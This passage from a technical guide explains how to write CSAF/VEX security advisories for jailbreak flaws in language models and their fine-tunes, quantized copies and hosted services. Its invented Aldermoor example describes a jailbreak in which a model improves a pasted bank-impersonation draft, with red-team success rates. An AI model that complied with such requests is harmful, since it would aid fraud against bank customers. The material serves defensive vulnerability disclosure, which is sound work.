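| A new variant of the attack works, but only on models already listed as affected | Update the description and success rates | 1.1.0 |
| A new variant breaks a "fixed" release | Move the release to "affected" and correct the remedy | 2.0.0 |
| A new attack brings out a different flaw | Add a second vulnerability, or publish a separate advisory | 2.0.0 if in the same file |
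| Northfield finds a new descendant | Add it to the product tree with a status | 2.0.0 |
| A model "under investigation" passes its tests | Move it to "not affected", with the evidence | 1.1.0 |
| A model predicted to be affected passes its tests | Move it to "not affected", with the evidence | 2.0.0 |
| Someone finds a better filter | Add a mitigation | 1.1.0 |
| The text contains a spelling mistake | Correct it | 1.0.1 |

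People may upload new descendants of a popular model every day, and if Northfield updated its file for each one, customers would have to check their inventories daily. Northfield could instead add routine discoveries once a month and publish immediately only for a failed fix or a widely used model. Meanwhile, makers can publish their own VEX statements without a change to Northfield's file.

A failed fix needs a particularly clear entry, because some customers will have removed their filters after reading "fixed". The entry should give the date of the failed test, the new success rate and the precautions to restore. If the new attack fits the original definition of the flaw class, Northfield should keep the same identifier.

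The 2.1 draft has separate profiles for advisories that an author withdraws or replaces. Withdrawal is appropriate if the flaw never existed, for example because the judge counted harmless stories as weapon instructions. If Northfield combines two advisories into one, it should mark the old ones as superseded and link them to the new one. Both profiles require an explanation and forbid the product tree and the vulnerabilities section, so the advisory loses all its statuses. Northfield should therefore not withdraw an advisory just because it has retired the model, since people may still be running copies.

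### Generating advisories automatically

Software can do some of this work. *Execution-Bound Advisory Automation for Agentic AI* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that generates CSAF files with VEX statuses from AIBOMs and runtime records of an AI application's behavior.

The system first records the exact model files, prompt templates, tools and security settings. It then runs the application, logs events such as network connections and tool calls, and looks up the components in vulnerability databases. It marks a vulnerability as "affected" only if the component is present, the application uses it and the environment allows the attack. For example, a flaw in a web request library is marked "not affected" if a network policy blocks the connections an attacker would need. The system signs the resulting file, then repeats the run to check that it gets the same result.

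Radanliev and colleagues tested it on about 10,000 component entries in synthetic workloads. About 62% of the entries came from real software and the rest were artificial. They compared the system with ordinary matching of components to known vulnerabilities:

| Measure | Ordinary matching | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reported vulnerabilities that were correct) | 0.71 | 0.96 |
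| Recall (share of the correct ones that it reported) | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| F1 (a combination of the two) | 0.78 | 0.93 |

False positives fell by up to 42%. Adding AI components to the inventory changed the outcome in 31% of AI-specific cases. The paper describes the 31% as a share of AI components in one place and as a share of their vulnerabilities in another. Only the second makes sense, because just 17% of the AI components had a known vulnerability.

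The "correct" answers came from the system's own rules, so the scores measure consistency with those rules rather than real-world accuracy. Radanliev and colleagues acknowledge this and present the results as evidence that the approach is feasible.

The experiment provides no evidence about behavioral flaws. The system starts from known vulnerabilities in components, and most behavioral flaws have no entry in the databases it searches. It also ignores the content of the model's answers so that repeated runs give identical results. A chatbot may make the same network connections and tool calls whether it writes weapon instructions or a recipe.

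The rules also tend toward "not affected" when evidence is missing. That would be dangerous for a behavioral flaw, because a short test will usually miss misbehavior that occurs in 1% of conversations.

Parts of the system could still be useful. It records the model, prompts, tools and settings that another tester needs to repeat a behavioral test, and its logs could support a claim that an agent had no permission to edit files. To cover behavioral flaws, developers would have to replace the database search with the advisory's published test. Repeated runs would then produce different answers, so the final check would have to compare success rates and their margins of error instead of looking for an identical file.

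## What open-source advisories teach

Open-source developers have copied, changed and republished each other's code for decades, often without telling the original author. Researchers have measured how long flaws survive in those copies, and security teams have tried several remedies, some of which would also work for models.

### Copies that nobody updates

A developer who copies a library's files into a project, instead of listing the library as a dependency, gets none of the library's later fixes and usually no warning about its flaws. Researchers call a known flaw that remains in copied code an orphan vulnerability.

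In *Large Scale Study of Orphan Vulnerabilities in the Software Supply Chain*, Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) started with 3,615 vulnerabilities, each repaired by a change to a single file. They searched 173 million open-source repositories for files whose hashes matched the versions from before the repair, and found about 3.04 million copies in some 719,000 projects. Projects had left 94.4% of these copies unchanged, replaced 3.3% with the repaired file, and edited 2.3% in some other way. Half of the repairs took less than 80 days, but the mean was 459 days. In projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, half took more than three years.

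These figures are rough. Most of the projects were tiny, and some of the copied files may date from before the flaw existed. But a search by hash misses any copy that someone edited before adding it to a project.

Dependency scanners miss most of these copies because they read only declared dependencies. According to *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026), one study estimated that dependency analysis can detect only 2.43% of the code reuse between projects. Another found 6,292 JavaScript packages that contained a second package without declaring it. Of these, 207 had vulnerabilities that the standard audit tool couldn't detect.

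Writing to people directly worked much better. Reid and colleagues emailed popular projects that had a published security contact and still contained a vulnerable file. Two thirds replied, and half of the notified projects fixed the flaw within a month. These projects were unusually well run, since only 1.7% of all the projects with copied flaws had a security policy. Still, the same approach can be applied to models almost unchanged. The maker of a fine-tune should put a contact address in the model card, and Northfield should use it to report flaws.

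Searching by hash can find only exact copies of a flawed model. *Tracing Vulnerable Code Lineage* (2021) examined projects that had copied a vulnerable file from the compression library LZ4 and classified 36,284 as vulnerable, 12,042 as safe and 7,443 as unknown. The unknown projects had edited the file, so its hash matched neither the flawed version nor the repaired one. Nearly every full fine-tune of Northfield 2 would be in the unknown group.

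### Forks and version ranges

A fork is a copy of a whole project that someone develops separately. PANDA, a tool for analyzing programs, began as a fork of the emulator QEMU and has developed independently for over a decade. When QEMU's developers fixed a serious flaw, CVE-2019-13164, the old code remained in PANDA. A list of affected QEMU versions is little help to PANDA's users, because PANDA isn't a version of QEMU.

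An OSV record can give the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that fixed it, instead of a handwritten list of affected versions. A program can then find the affected versions by checking which ones have the first commit in their history but not the second. This can also work for forks, because a fork keeps the commits from before the split, with the same hashes.

OSV's own database doesn't take full advantage of this, because it analyzes only the repository named in each record. It therefore misses PANDA's later commits, which exist only in PANDA's repository. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2025) traced flaws through an archive of more than 5 billion commits from across the internet. Starting from 7,162 repositories, it found 2.2 million forks with potentially vulnerable commits of their own. In 1.7 million of these forks, the latest version still had no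 recognized fix.

They then checked 195 cases by hand, all involving serious flaws in popular forks. The fix was missing in 135 of them, or 69%. Thirteen maintainers replied, confirming nine flaws and rejecting four. Sony's developers repaired a version of the Linux kernel for its phones within days, but most of the maintainers who replied said they lacked the people to keep up with the original project.

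Lefeuvre and colleagues had to discard 143 of 347 vulnerabilities before checking any forks because the recorded ranges were too imprecise. For many, the commit listed as the fix contained an entire new release, so nobody could tell which change had repaired the flaw.

Northfield can find models to test in a similar way, by following the declared parent links down from the affected snapshot of Northfield 2. As with the forks, the models on the resulting list may or may not have the flaw.

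When developers merge two branches of code, Lefeuvre and colleagues' program treats the result as repaired if either branch contained the fix. Applying this rule to models would be dangerous, because merging a repaired model with a flawed one doesn't guarantee a repaired result.

### Repairs that scanners don't recognize

A backport is a fix applied to an older version of a program. Linux distributions often backport fixes because their customers want them without the other changes in a new release. The fixed program's version number may still look old, so a scanner that relies on it raises a false alarm.

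There can be many false alarms. For Lefeuvre and colleagues, 69% of cases were correct, but only because they recognized fixes that maintainers had copied into their forks under new commit hashes. They matched these fixes using a fingerprint of the change itself, which stays the same when someone applies the same edit elsewhere. Without the fingerprint, only 41% of the cases were correct. An earlier study by Dann and colleagues tested scanners on Java code that developers had forked, patched or repackaged. Only 34% of the 2,505 findings were correct, according to *Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025).

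A repaired fork of a package can also have a different name from the one used in public advisories. *Rolling Out a VEX Endpoint at HeroDevs* (2026) describes a company that publishes such forks of open-source packages. Its fork of one Angular package is called `@neverendingsupport/angular-core`, while public advisories list the original, `@angular/core`. The company had to build a system that links each fork to the original package's vulnerabilities before it could publish correct VEX statements.

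Even a single publisher can use inconsistent names. In Red Hat's older VEX files, a product's ID could change when a fix came out. OpenShift 4.18 was `red_hat_openshift_container_platform_4` before a fix and `9Base-RHOSE-4.18` after it. The company's new files use one naming scheme.

Suppose a hospital keeps its fine-tune of Northfield 2 but trains it further to resist the fiction jailbreak. The ancestry record still points to an affected model, and the fine-tune's name doesn't show the repair. The hospital can correct the record with a VEX statement, but the fingerprint method doesn't work here because two hospitals could teach their models the same refusals and end up with completely different changes to the weights.

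### Scanners that disagree

A VEX statement saves work only if customers' software can use it. In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025) gave seven scanners the same CycloneDX file with a VEX entry that ruled out a vulnerability. Only Dependency-Track suppressed the alert, and a user had to start the VEX processing by hand. Grype warned that it couldn't use the entry, and the other five ignored it without a warning. Some developers updated their scanners after learning of the results, so current versions may do better.

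The same experiment found a worse problem for hosted models, which don't have package URLs. Some scanners displayed components without one but never looked them up, and most gave no warning. A company could therefore add Northfield's hosted service to its inventory, see it on the screen and never get an alert.

Rosso and colleagues' remedy was to give each scanner small files with known correct answers. Northfield could do the same for its customers by publishing a sample inventory that contains an invented model, along with an advisory that lists the model as affected under an identifier reserved for tests. A customer whose scanner shows no alert would know that real advisories may not get through either.

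Tools that write VEX files also give different results. Churakova and colleagues ran seven of them on 48 software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. The tools reported between 191 and 18,680 vulnerabilities. Trivy's and Grype's results overlapped most, sharing 69.4% of their combined findings, and no finding appeared in all seven reports. The experiment didn't establish which tools were right.

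The main factor seems to have been which vulnerability databases the tools searched. Pairs of tools that used similar databases tended to produce similar reports, with a correlation of 0.88. Databases can also give the same flaw different names. For example, one flaw in the Python library Jinja has a CVE ID, a GitHub ID and an ID from the security company Snyk. Customers would have the same trouble if Northfield, AVID and a model hub each invented an identifier for the fiction jailbreak, so each record should include the others' identifiers as aliases.

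### Why so few projects publish VEX

Many projects publish no VEX statements. In *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, Fucci, Romano and colleagues (2025) wrote VEX files for 40 open-source projects and offered the files to the maintainers. These projects already published SBOMs, so they were more likely than most to be interested. Two accepted the file, ten rejected it and 28 never reviewed it. Maintainers worried that the file would soon be out of date and wanted software to update it automatically.

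The time required is another reason. Speakers at FOSDEM, an open-source conference, estimated that each VEX statement takes ten hours, or 3,000 hours for a project with 300 known vulnerabilities in its dependencies. That estimate may be too high, since experts in Shi, Tsien and colleagues' *VEX-Bench* (2026) needed about half an hour to decide whether a vulnerability in a dependency affected a project. But when five of them independently judged the same 15 cases, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.667, where 1 is perfect agreement).

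Checking whether a vulnerability affects a project removes many false alarms. Experts in Shi and colleagues' study judged 75 cases from popular projects and found that 53 (70.7%) were not affected. In 38 of these, the project never ran the vulnerable code. AI agents could do some of this checking, but the ones tested would have made the dangerous mistake of declaring some affected projects safe. Claude Opus 4.6 recognized 88% of the affected projects and GPT-5.5 recognized 73%. Newer models may make fewer such errors.

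Customers also have trouble finding the statements that do exist. Some vendors offer them through an API, and others put them on a web page, in a package registry or next to the source code. OpenSSF's *Signal in the Noise* (2026) draws on months of interviews with software producers, maintainers and vendors, and describes organizations still struggling with tools, policy and regulation.

Docker attaches VEX statements to the hardened containers it publishes, so a scanner can get a product and its status together without searching for the status. The maker of a fine-tune could put a VEX file in the same repository as the weights. Automatic updates are harder to carry over to models, because a scheduled program can repeat the published test but can't invent new attacks.

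### Who maintains the records

A project's maintainers know its code best but often have the least time. GitHub employs people to review entries in its advisory database, and its Dependabot tool uses the reviewed entries to alert projects that declare an affected dependency. Linux distributions go further and determine the vulnerability status of the packages they build.

*VEX scans*, a set of working instructions from the Rancher team at the Linux company SUSE, shows how a distributor can avoid false "not affected" claims. Each Rancher release includes hundreds of container images, many with components from other projects. The team may publish a "not affected" claim about a product only after a program or a person has confirmed it. If the claim holds for only one version, it must name that version, because a claim that names no version applies to all of them.

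The instructions also forbid "not affected" claims about flaws in the Go programming language's standard library, because such flaws are likely to be real and mistakes are easy to make. The team must instead rebuild the program with a newer version of Go, which also removes other known flaws. Someone who publishes quantized copies could follow the same rule by making new copies from the repaired weights when Northfield repairs its model, instead of arguing that the old ones are safe.

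Distributors make mistakes too. According to one ticket in Red Hat's issue tracker, scanners relying on the company's VEX data would miss vulnerabilities in several variants of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9. In another, a customer compared the VEX files with Red Hat's older data and found some fixes missing. A model maker could easily make the first mistake by publishing a status for its full-precision model and forgetting the 4-bit copy.

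Each of these groups has a rough counterpart among the people who publish models:

| Open source | Closest counterpart for models | What carries over | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer of the original project | Developer of the base model | Describes the flaw and publishes a repair | The repair may only reduce the flaw |
| Linux distribution | Publisher of many quantized copies | Makes new copies from a repaired original and gives each a status | Rounding can change behavior, so each copy needs a test |
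| Maintainer of a long-lived fork | Maker of a fine-tune | Issues statuses for its own version | Can't simply copy the repair into its version |
| GitHub | Model hub | Alerts people who declared an affected parent | Can match names and hashes, but seldom knows how a model behaves |

A hub such as Hugging Face could help most by alerting the owners of derived models when Northfield publishes an advisory. It already stores parent labels and records which accounts own those models.

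Since February 2024, the Linux kernel's developers have assigned their own CVE IDs, and they give one to nearly every bug fix that might matter for security. They reason that almost any kernel bug could be exploitable, and that this is often unclear when someone fixes it. This avoids long arguments about which bugs should get an ID, but leaves everyone downstream with thousands of entries to sort. A company can dismiss many of them because it doesn't use the affected part of the kernel.

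The maker of a fine-tune can't take this shortcut, because it can't leave out the parts of Northfield 2 it doesn't need. If Northfield issued an identifier for every undesirable behavior that changed between two releases, the maker would have to run a separate test for each. Northfield should instead publish a threshold for issuing identifiers.

### Too many reports

The organizations that maintain these records are already overloaded. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that the CVE list grew by 48,171 entries in 2025 and that one analyst forecast about 70,000 more for 2026.

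The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE entries. NIST (2026) announced on April 15 that it would no longer try to do this for every entry. Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still couldn't keep up. NIST moved its backlog of entries published before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score if the submitter had provided one.

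According to MeriTalk, NIST now prioritizes certain vulnerabilities, including those in software that the federal government uses or that federal policy designates as critical. Anyone can request details for other entries, but a quick response isn't guaranteed. A behavioral flaw with a CVE ID may therefore never get a product list from NIST, so the advisory's author should supply exact model identifiers from the start.

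On July 30, 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on vulnerabilities discovered with AI. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. Most of those who described the change said a smaller share of reports was useful, though a few had seen the opposite. AI had also made weak reports harder to recognize, because they now looked professional.

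Several of the problems discussed there also apply to models:

- **Product mapping.** Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to connect a flaw in an original component to the products that contain it. Olandt recommended recording the original source's package URL in the SBOM. The equivalent for a fine-tune is the package URL of its base model, with the commit.
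- **Duplicates.** Ken Williams of Broadcom said that companies find flaws themselves and then receive the same findings from outsiders months later. Jailbreaks will produce even more duplicates, because every rewording can look like a new discovery. A clear definition of the flaw class lets a developer add a new prompt to an existing advisory.
- **Work for maintainers.** Christopher Robinson of the Linux Foundation wanted companies that depend on open source to contribute expertise, patches and tools. Stig Palmquist, who works on an archive of Perl packages, asked for short reports with only what a maintainer needs to reproduce the problem. The maker of a small fine-tune would need the same kind of help.
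- **Abandoned projects.** CISA's Daniel Larson described AI tools that find flaws in projects where nobody is clearly responsible for assigning a CVE ID. Many fine-tunes will have the same problem when their makers move on. If the maker doesn't respond, a hub could at least attach Northfield's warning to the model's page.

Chris Nims of the bank Capital One favors fixing a software flaw over debating whether it is exploitable, because the debate can take longer than the fix. About 80% of the AI-written fixes he discussed needed no changes from a human. His advice is less useful for models, because retraining a model costs much more than changing a few lines of code and can damage the model's other abilities.

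### Comparing and rebuilding

Most remedies that work for software depend on reading the code. To check a fork, Lefeuvre and colleagues read the description of the flaw, looked at the lines the fix had changed, and searched the fork for an equivalent repair. They didn't have to run the program or ask its maintainer. They could also exclude many forks automatically. In 43% of the cases they considered at that stage, at least one of the files the fix had changed was no longer in the fork, so the flaw probably didn't apply.

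A program can subtract Northfield 2's weights from a fine-tune's just as easily, but the resulting billions of small differences don't show whether the fiction jailbreak still works.

Rebuilding a fine-tuned model is also harder than rebuilding a package. A distribution can patch a package's source code and recompile it, and the rest of the program should work as before. The hospital would need its original training data and settings to rebuild its fine-tune on Northfield 2.1. It would then have to repeat its medical tests, because the new model might give worse advice. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed in training can change how often a model refuses harmful requests. A quantized copy is easier to rebuild, because its publisher can quickly run the same conversion on the repaired weights.

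Models can also be easier to check for a flaw than programs that use a flawed library. Whether the library's flaw affects a program depends on how that program uses the library, so an expert has to study each program separately. With Northfield's test, the makers of forty fine-tunes can all run the same 300 prompts without such a study, even if they have lost their training data. A customer can also run the prompts on a hosted model whose weights are secret.

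## A complete advisory for an invented model family

Everything in this example is invented. A developer called Aldermoor publishes the weights of a language model, Aldermoor 1. The developer's usage policy forbids help with fraud, and the model nearly always refuses to write a message that impersonates a bank. On October 12, 2026, a researcher tells Aldermoor that if a user pastes in a clumsy draft of such a message and asks for corrections, the model often returns a convincing version.

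Four other products descend from Aldermoor 1 or use it. A volunteer called Pinmill distributes a 4-bit copy. Harrow, a small company, has fine-tuned the model to write letters for banks. Aldermoor has distilled Aldermoor 1 into a smaller model, Aldermoor Mini, which started from its own random weights. Aldermoor also runs a hosted service, Aldermoor Chat, with a filter in front of Aldermoor 1.

### From the report to a status

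The researcher's report contains 20 prompts, and 5 of them trigger the flaw when Aldermoor tries them. Aldermoor writes a definition of the flaw class, and people who haven't seen those prompts use it to write 300 new ones. The new prompts succeed about as often on Aldermoor 1, so the definition seems to capture the flaw. Aldermoor then tries each new prompt once on every product, and two people check every answer that the automatic judge flags.

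Before the test, Aldermoor chose an illustrative rule based on 95% Wilson intervals:

- If the lower limit is above 5%, the product is affected.
- If the upper limit is below 2%, Aldermoor considers "not affected".
- Otherwise, the product is under investigation.

| Product | Relation to Aldermoor 1 | Successes in 300 attempts | 95% interval | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldermoor 1 | Base model | 62 | 16.5–25.6% | Affected |
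| Pinmill's copy | Quantized to 4 bits | 71 | 19.2–28.8% | Affected |
| Harrow Letters 1 | Fine-tune | 9 | 1.6–5.6% | Under investigation |
| Aldermoor Mini | Distilled student | 0 | 0–1.3% | Candidate for "not affected" |
| Aldermoor Chat | Hosted, with a filter | 2 | 0.2–2.4% | Under investigation |

A product with 23 or more successes in 300 attempts is affected, one with 0 or 1 is a candidate for "not affected", and anything in between needs more work. Pinmill's copy did slightly worse than the original, but the difference of nine successes could easily be chance.

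The attack succeeded in only 3% of attempts against Harrow's model, but the interval extends past 5%. Aldermoor would list an untested fine-tune as affected by default, but it lists this one as "under investigation" because the test result is encouraging, though not conclusive. The two successful attacks against Aldermoor Chat show that its filter doesn't stop every known attack, so Aldermoor can't use the justification `inline_mitigations_already_exist`.

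Under this rule, a product whose true rate is 3% would never leave "under investigation", because more attempts would only narrow the interval around 3%. CISA expects that status to end when the investigation reaches a conclusion. Aldermoor therefore sets a deadline of December 18, after which it will list any product still under investigation as affected.

A clean test alone isn't enough to mark Aldermoor Mini as "not affected". Two testers who broke Aldermoor 1 within an hour also spend 30 hours trying to break Mini and fail. Aldermoor then gives Mini that status.

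### The product tree

Aldermoor warns Pinmill and Harrow privately on October 19 and publishes the advisory on November 18. Aldermoor uses CSAF 2.0 because its customers' tools support that version. The document category is `csaf_security_advisory`, the profile for a first notice. The distribution label is `WHITE`, which is renamed `CLEAR` in the 2.1 draft. The file's status is `interim` because Aldermoor is still testing two products.

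```json
"product_tree": {
  "full_product_names": [
    {
      "name": "Aldermoor 1",
      "product_id": "BASE",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/aldermoor/aldermoor-1@3f9a1c07be52d8640e7b91ca25f6d0483ab7e91c"
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "Aldermoor 1, 4-bit copy by Pinmill",
      "product_id": "COPY-4BIT",
      "product_identification_helper": {
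        "hashes": [
          {
            "file_hashes": [
              {
                "algorithm": "sha256",
                "value": "9b27e04f5ac8136de7f290b41c6ad83570be4f92a3d1685c0f47eb29d68a135e"
              }
            ],
            "filename": "aldermoor-1-q4.gguf"
          }
        ],
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/pinmill/aldermoor-1@81d04e6ac39f7b2516e8a0d35cb9f7421d60e8b3#aldermoor-1-q4.gguf"
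      }
    },
    {
      "name": "Harrow Letters 1",
      "product_id": "FINE-TUNE",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/harrow/letters-1@c65b20f9174ad3e88b0f5e61a92c7d34f018b6a7"
      }
    },
    {
      "name": "Aldermoor Mini",
      "product_id": "STUDENT",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/aldermoor/aldermoor-mini@0ae7d5138c64bf920d17e35a6bf8c249e1735d0b"
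      }
    },
    {
      "name": "Aldermoor Chat as of November 2, 2026",
      "product_id": "HOSTED",
      "product_identification_helper": {
        "x_generic_uris": [
          {
            "namespace": "tag:aldermoor.example,2026:services",
            "uri": "tag:aldermoor.example,2026:services/chat/2026-11-02"
          }
        ]
      }
    }
  ]
}
```

The five products are in a flat list, which is valid and easier to read than a tree for so few. The package URLs include commits, and the hosted service has a dated URI. The 4-bit copy also has a hash, so it can still be identified if someone renames the file. The complete advisory file would include hashes for the other published weights too.

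The *CSAF Author Guide* for Secvisogram, a CSAF editor, advises adding a note titled "Product Description" to any advisory with a product tree. Aldermoor uses this note to explain how the five products are related and how far it searched: "We found 38 declared descendants on Hugging Face and have tested two of them. A model that is not listed here may still have the flaw."

### The flaw description

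The next fragment is the start of the only entry in the `vulnerabilities` section:

```json
"ids": [
  {
    "system_name": "Aldermoor Advisory ID",
    "text": "ALDERMOOR-2026-003"
  }
],
"notes": [
  {
    "category": "description",
    "text": "The user pastes a draft message that impersonates a bank and asks for corrections. The model returns a message that a fraudster could send. Direct requests for such messages, and examples written for fraud training, are outside this class.",
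    "title": "Flaw class"
  },
  {
    "category": "details",
    "text": "We tried 300 different prompts once on each product, at temperature 1.0 and with no added system prompt. Successes: Aldermoor 1, 62; Pinmill's 4-bit copy, 71; Harrow Letters 1, 9; Aldermoor Mini, 0; Aldermoor Chat, 2.",
    "title": "Test and results"
  }
],
"title": "Aldermoor 1 improves fraudulent messages when asked to correct them"
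```

Aldermoor uses its own identifier because no CNA has assigned a CVE ID. The definition and the results are in separate notes so that Aldermoor can update the numbers without appearing to change the flaw. The prompts are in a restricted version of the advisory.

Aldermoor leaves the weakness category empty because the closest candidate, described in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, doesn't fit a request that the user writes in full. It also omits a CVSS score because the jailbreak doesn't damage any system. A full validator will warn about the missing score and issue informational messages about the missing CVE ID and weakness category. None of these makes the file invalid, and Aldermoor shouldn't invent values to avoid them.

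### Statuses and remedies

The same entry continues with the statuses and the evidence for "not affected":

```json
"product_status": {
  "known_affected": ["BASE", "COPY-4BIT"],
  "known_not_affected": ["STUDENT"],
  "under_investigation": ["FINE-TUNE", "HOSTED"]
},
"threats": [
  {
    "category": "impact",
    "date": "2026-11-16T00:00:00Z",
    "details": "0 of 300 attempts succeeded (upper 95% limit: 1.3%). Two testers then tried to break the model for 30 hours without success. They broke Aldermoor 1 within an hour. We will repeat the tests by May 16, 2027.",
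    "product_ids": ["STUDENT"]
  }
]
```

Aldermoor writes an impact statement based on the tests, because `component_not_present` would be weak evidence for a distilled student.

The remedies are the last part of the entry:

```json
"remediations": [
  {
    "category": "mitigation",
    "details": "Put the filter released with this advisory in front of the model. It reduces the risk but does not remove the flaw. We expect to release repaired weights by February 26, 2027.",
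    "product_ids": ["BASE", "COPY-4BIT"]
  },
  {
    "category": "none_available",
    "details": "Testing continues. We will update this status by December 18, 2026.",
    "product_ids": ["FINE-TUNE", "HOSTED"]
  }
]
```

The filter is listed as a `mitigation` because a few attacks still get through it. CSAF 2.0 has no `fix_planned` category, so the date of the planned repair goes in the text. An optional test in CSAF 2.0 checks that even a product under investigation has a remedy, so the second remedy is `none_available`, which passes the test without suggesting an untested fix.

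### Harrow's own VEX statement

Harrow has reason to worry about a 3% success rate, because its model writes unusually good bank letters. Harrow also notices that Aldermoor's prompt writers had tried their prompts only on Aldermoor 1. Harrow's testers experiment with their own model until they understand which drafts it will correct, then write 600 new prompts that fit Aldermoor's definition. This time 51 succeed, or 8.5%, with an interval of 6.5% to 11.0%. The lower limit is above 5%, so the model is affected.

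Harrow shouldn't add these results to the earlier ones to get a lower average, because the two tests used different kinds of prompts and an attacker can choose the kind that works. On December 3, it publishes a separate file with the category `csaf_vex`:

```json
"product_tree": {
  "full_product_names": [
    {
      "name": "Harrow Letters 1",
      "product_id": "HL1",
      "product_identification_helper": {
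        "purl": "pkg:huggingface/harrow/letters-1@c65b20f9174ad3e88b0f5e61a92c7d34f018b6a7"
      }
    }
  ]
},
"vulnerabilities": [
  {
    "ids": [
      {
        "system_name": "Aldermoor Advisory ID",
        "text": "ALDERMOOR-2026-003"
      }
    ],
    "notes": [
      {
        "category": "details",
        "text": "51 of 600 attempts succeeded (95% interval: 6.5% to 11.0%). We wrote the prompts for this model. None of them appeared in Aldermoor's test.",
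        "title": "Retest of December 1, 2026"
      }
    ],
    "product_status": {
      "known_affected": ["HL1"]
    },
    "remediations": [
      {
        "category": "mitigation",
        "details": "Use Aldermoor's filter and do not offer this model to the public. We expect to release a retrained version by March 31, 2027.",
        "product_ids": ["HL1"]
      }
    ]
  }
]
```

Harrow copies Aldermoor's identifier exactly so that programs can connect the two files. It doesn't need to copy the product ID, because a product ID has meaning only within its own file, and programs can match the model by its package URL.

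Aldermoor's file still lists Harrow's model as under investigation. OASIS defines that status as a promise to give the result in a later release of the same document, so Aldermoor has to publish version 2.0.0 with the model moved to `known_affected` and Harrow's advice attached. Until it does, customers who read only Aldermoor's file won't know about the retest.

### A deployer reads the advisory

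Larkhill, a mail-order company, uses two language models. One helps 40 employees draft emails, and the other answers customers in a chat window on Larkhill's website. Larkhill keeps an AIBOM with the hashes, package URLs and declared ancestors of both. When Aldermoor's advisory arrives in November, Larkhill works through it like this:

1. **Match the identifiers.** After verifying the signature, Larkhill's software compares the advisory with the AIBOM. The email model's filename is `email-helper.gguf`, which appears nowhere in the advisory, but its hash matches Pinmill's 4-bit copy.
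2. **Act on the listed model.** Pinmill's copy is affected, and the remedy is a filter. Only employees can use the email model, and they approve every message before it goes out. Larkhill keeps it running and installs the filter within a week.
3. **Look up the unlisted model's ancestors.** The chat model matches nothing in the advisory, so the software raises no alert, but that isn't evidence that the model is safe. According to the AIBOM, a company called Oxley made the chat model by fine-tuning Aldermoor 1, from the same commit that the advisory lists. Larkhill therefore assumes for now that the model is affected.
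4. **Test the unlisted model.** Larkhill asks Oxley for a status. While it waits, it writes 60 prompts from the public definition, and 7 of them succeed. The interval is 5.8% to 22.2%, so the model is affected under Aldermoor's rule.
5. **Decide what to do about it.** Anyone on the internet can use the chat window, which makes the unlisted model the more urgent of the two. Larkhill puts the filter in front of it the same day, restricts it to questions about orders, and tests it again with new prompts.
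6. **Record and share the result.** Larkhill sends its results to Oxley and Aldermoor. It also writes a VEX statement for its own inventory, so that its software will raise an alert if another team installs Oxley's model.

Sixty attempts were enough to confirm the flaw but would not have been enough to rule it out. Even if none had succeeded, the upper limit on the success rate would have been 6%, and Larkhill would have needed at least 189 attempts with no successes to bring it below 2%. If the AIBOM had not recorded the chat model's ancestry, Larkhill would have had no particular reason to test the model.

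### Errors that a validator will not catch

A validator can reject a file with missing fields or contradictory statuses, but it can't determine whether the statements are true. For example, the schema rules out the empty product tree in CERT/CC's file on the Time Bandit jailbreak, because a list of branches needs at least one entry. No rule prevents a publisher from listing only one of the eight services named in its text, as CERT/CC did for Inception. Before publishing, an author should check for these errors, which can all pass validation under CSAF 2.0, though some produce a warning:

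| Error | Why it can pass | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The text names an affected model that the product tree omits | Validators don't compare the text with the tree | Software raises no alert for that model |
| The category is the publisher's own, such as "Aldermoor Security Notice" | The validator applies only the Base profile | Nobody notices that a flaw has no product status |
| An Informational Advisory lists a repaired model in its product tree | The profile allows a product tree | Readers must assume that every listed product is affected |
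| A partial repair has the category `vendor_fix`, with no explanation | Any text is acceptable in `details` | Readers assume that the repair is complete |
| A Security Advisory gives no reason for "not affected" | Only the VEX profile requires one | Readers can't tell a tested model from a guess |
| One impact statement covers a group of forty models, of which the author tested one | A statement about a group counts for every member | Thirty-nine untested models appear to have passed |
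| Two flaws have the same publisher's identifier | The validator rejects repeated CVE IDs but not other repeated identifiers | A later "fixed" status could refer to either flaw |
| A status list has a misspelled name, or one from the 2.1 draft such as `unknown` | The 2.0 schema doesn't reject unfamiliar field names | Software ignores the whole list |
| A package URL has no commit | The commit is optional | A repaired model with the same name also matches |
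| A model has been under investigation for a year | The status has no time limit | Readers wait for a result that may never come |
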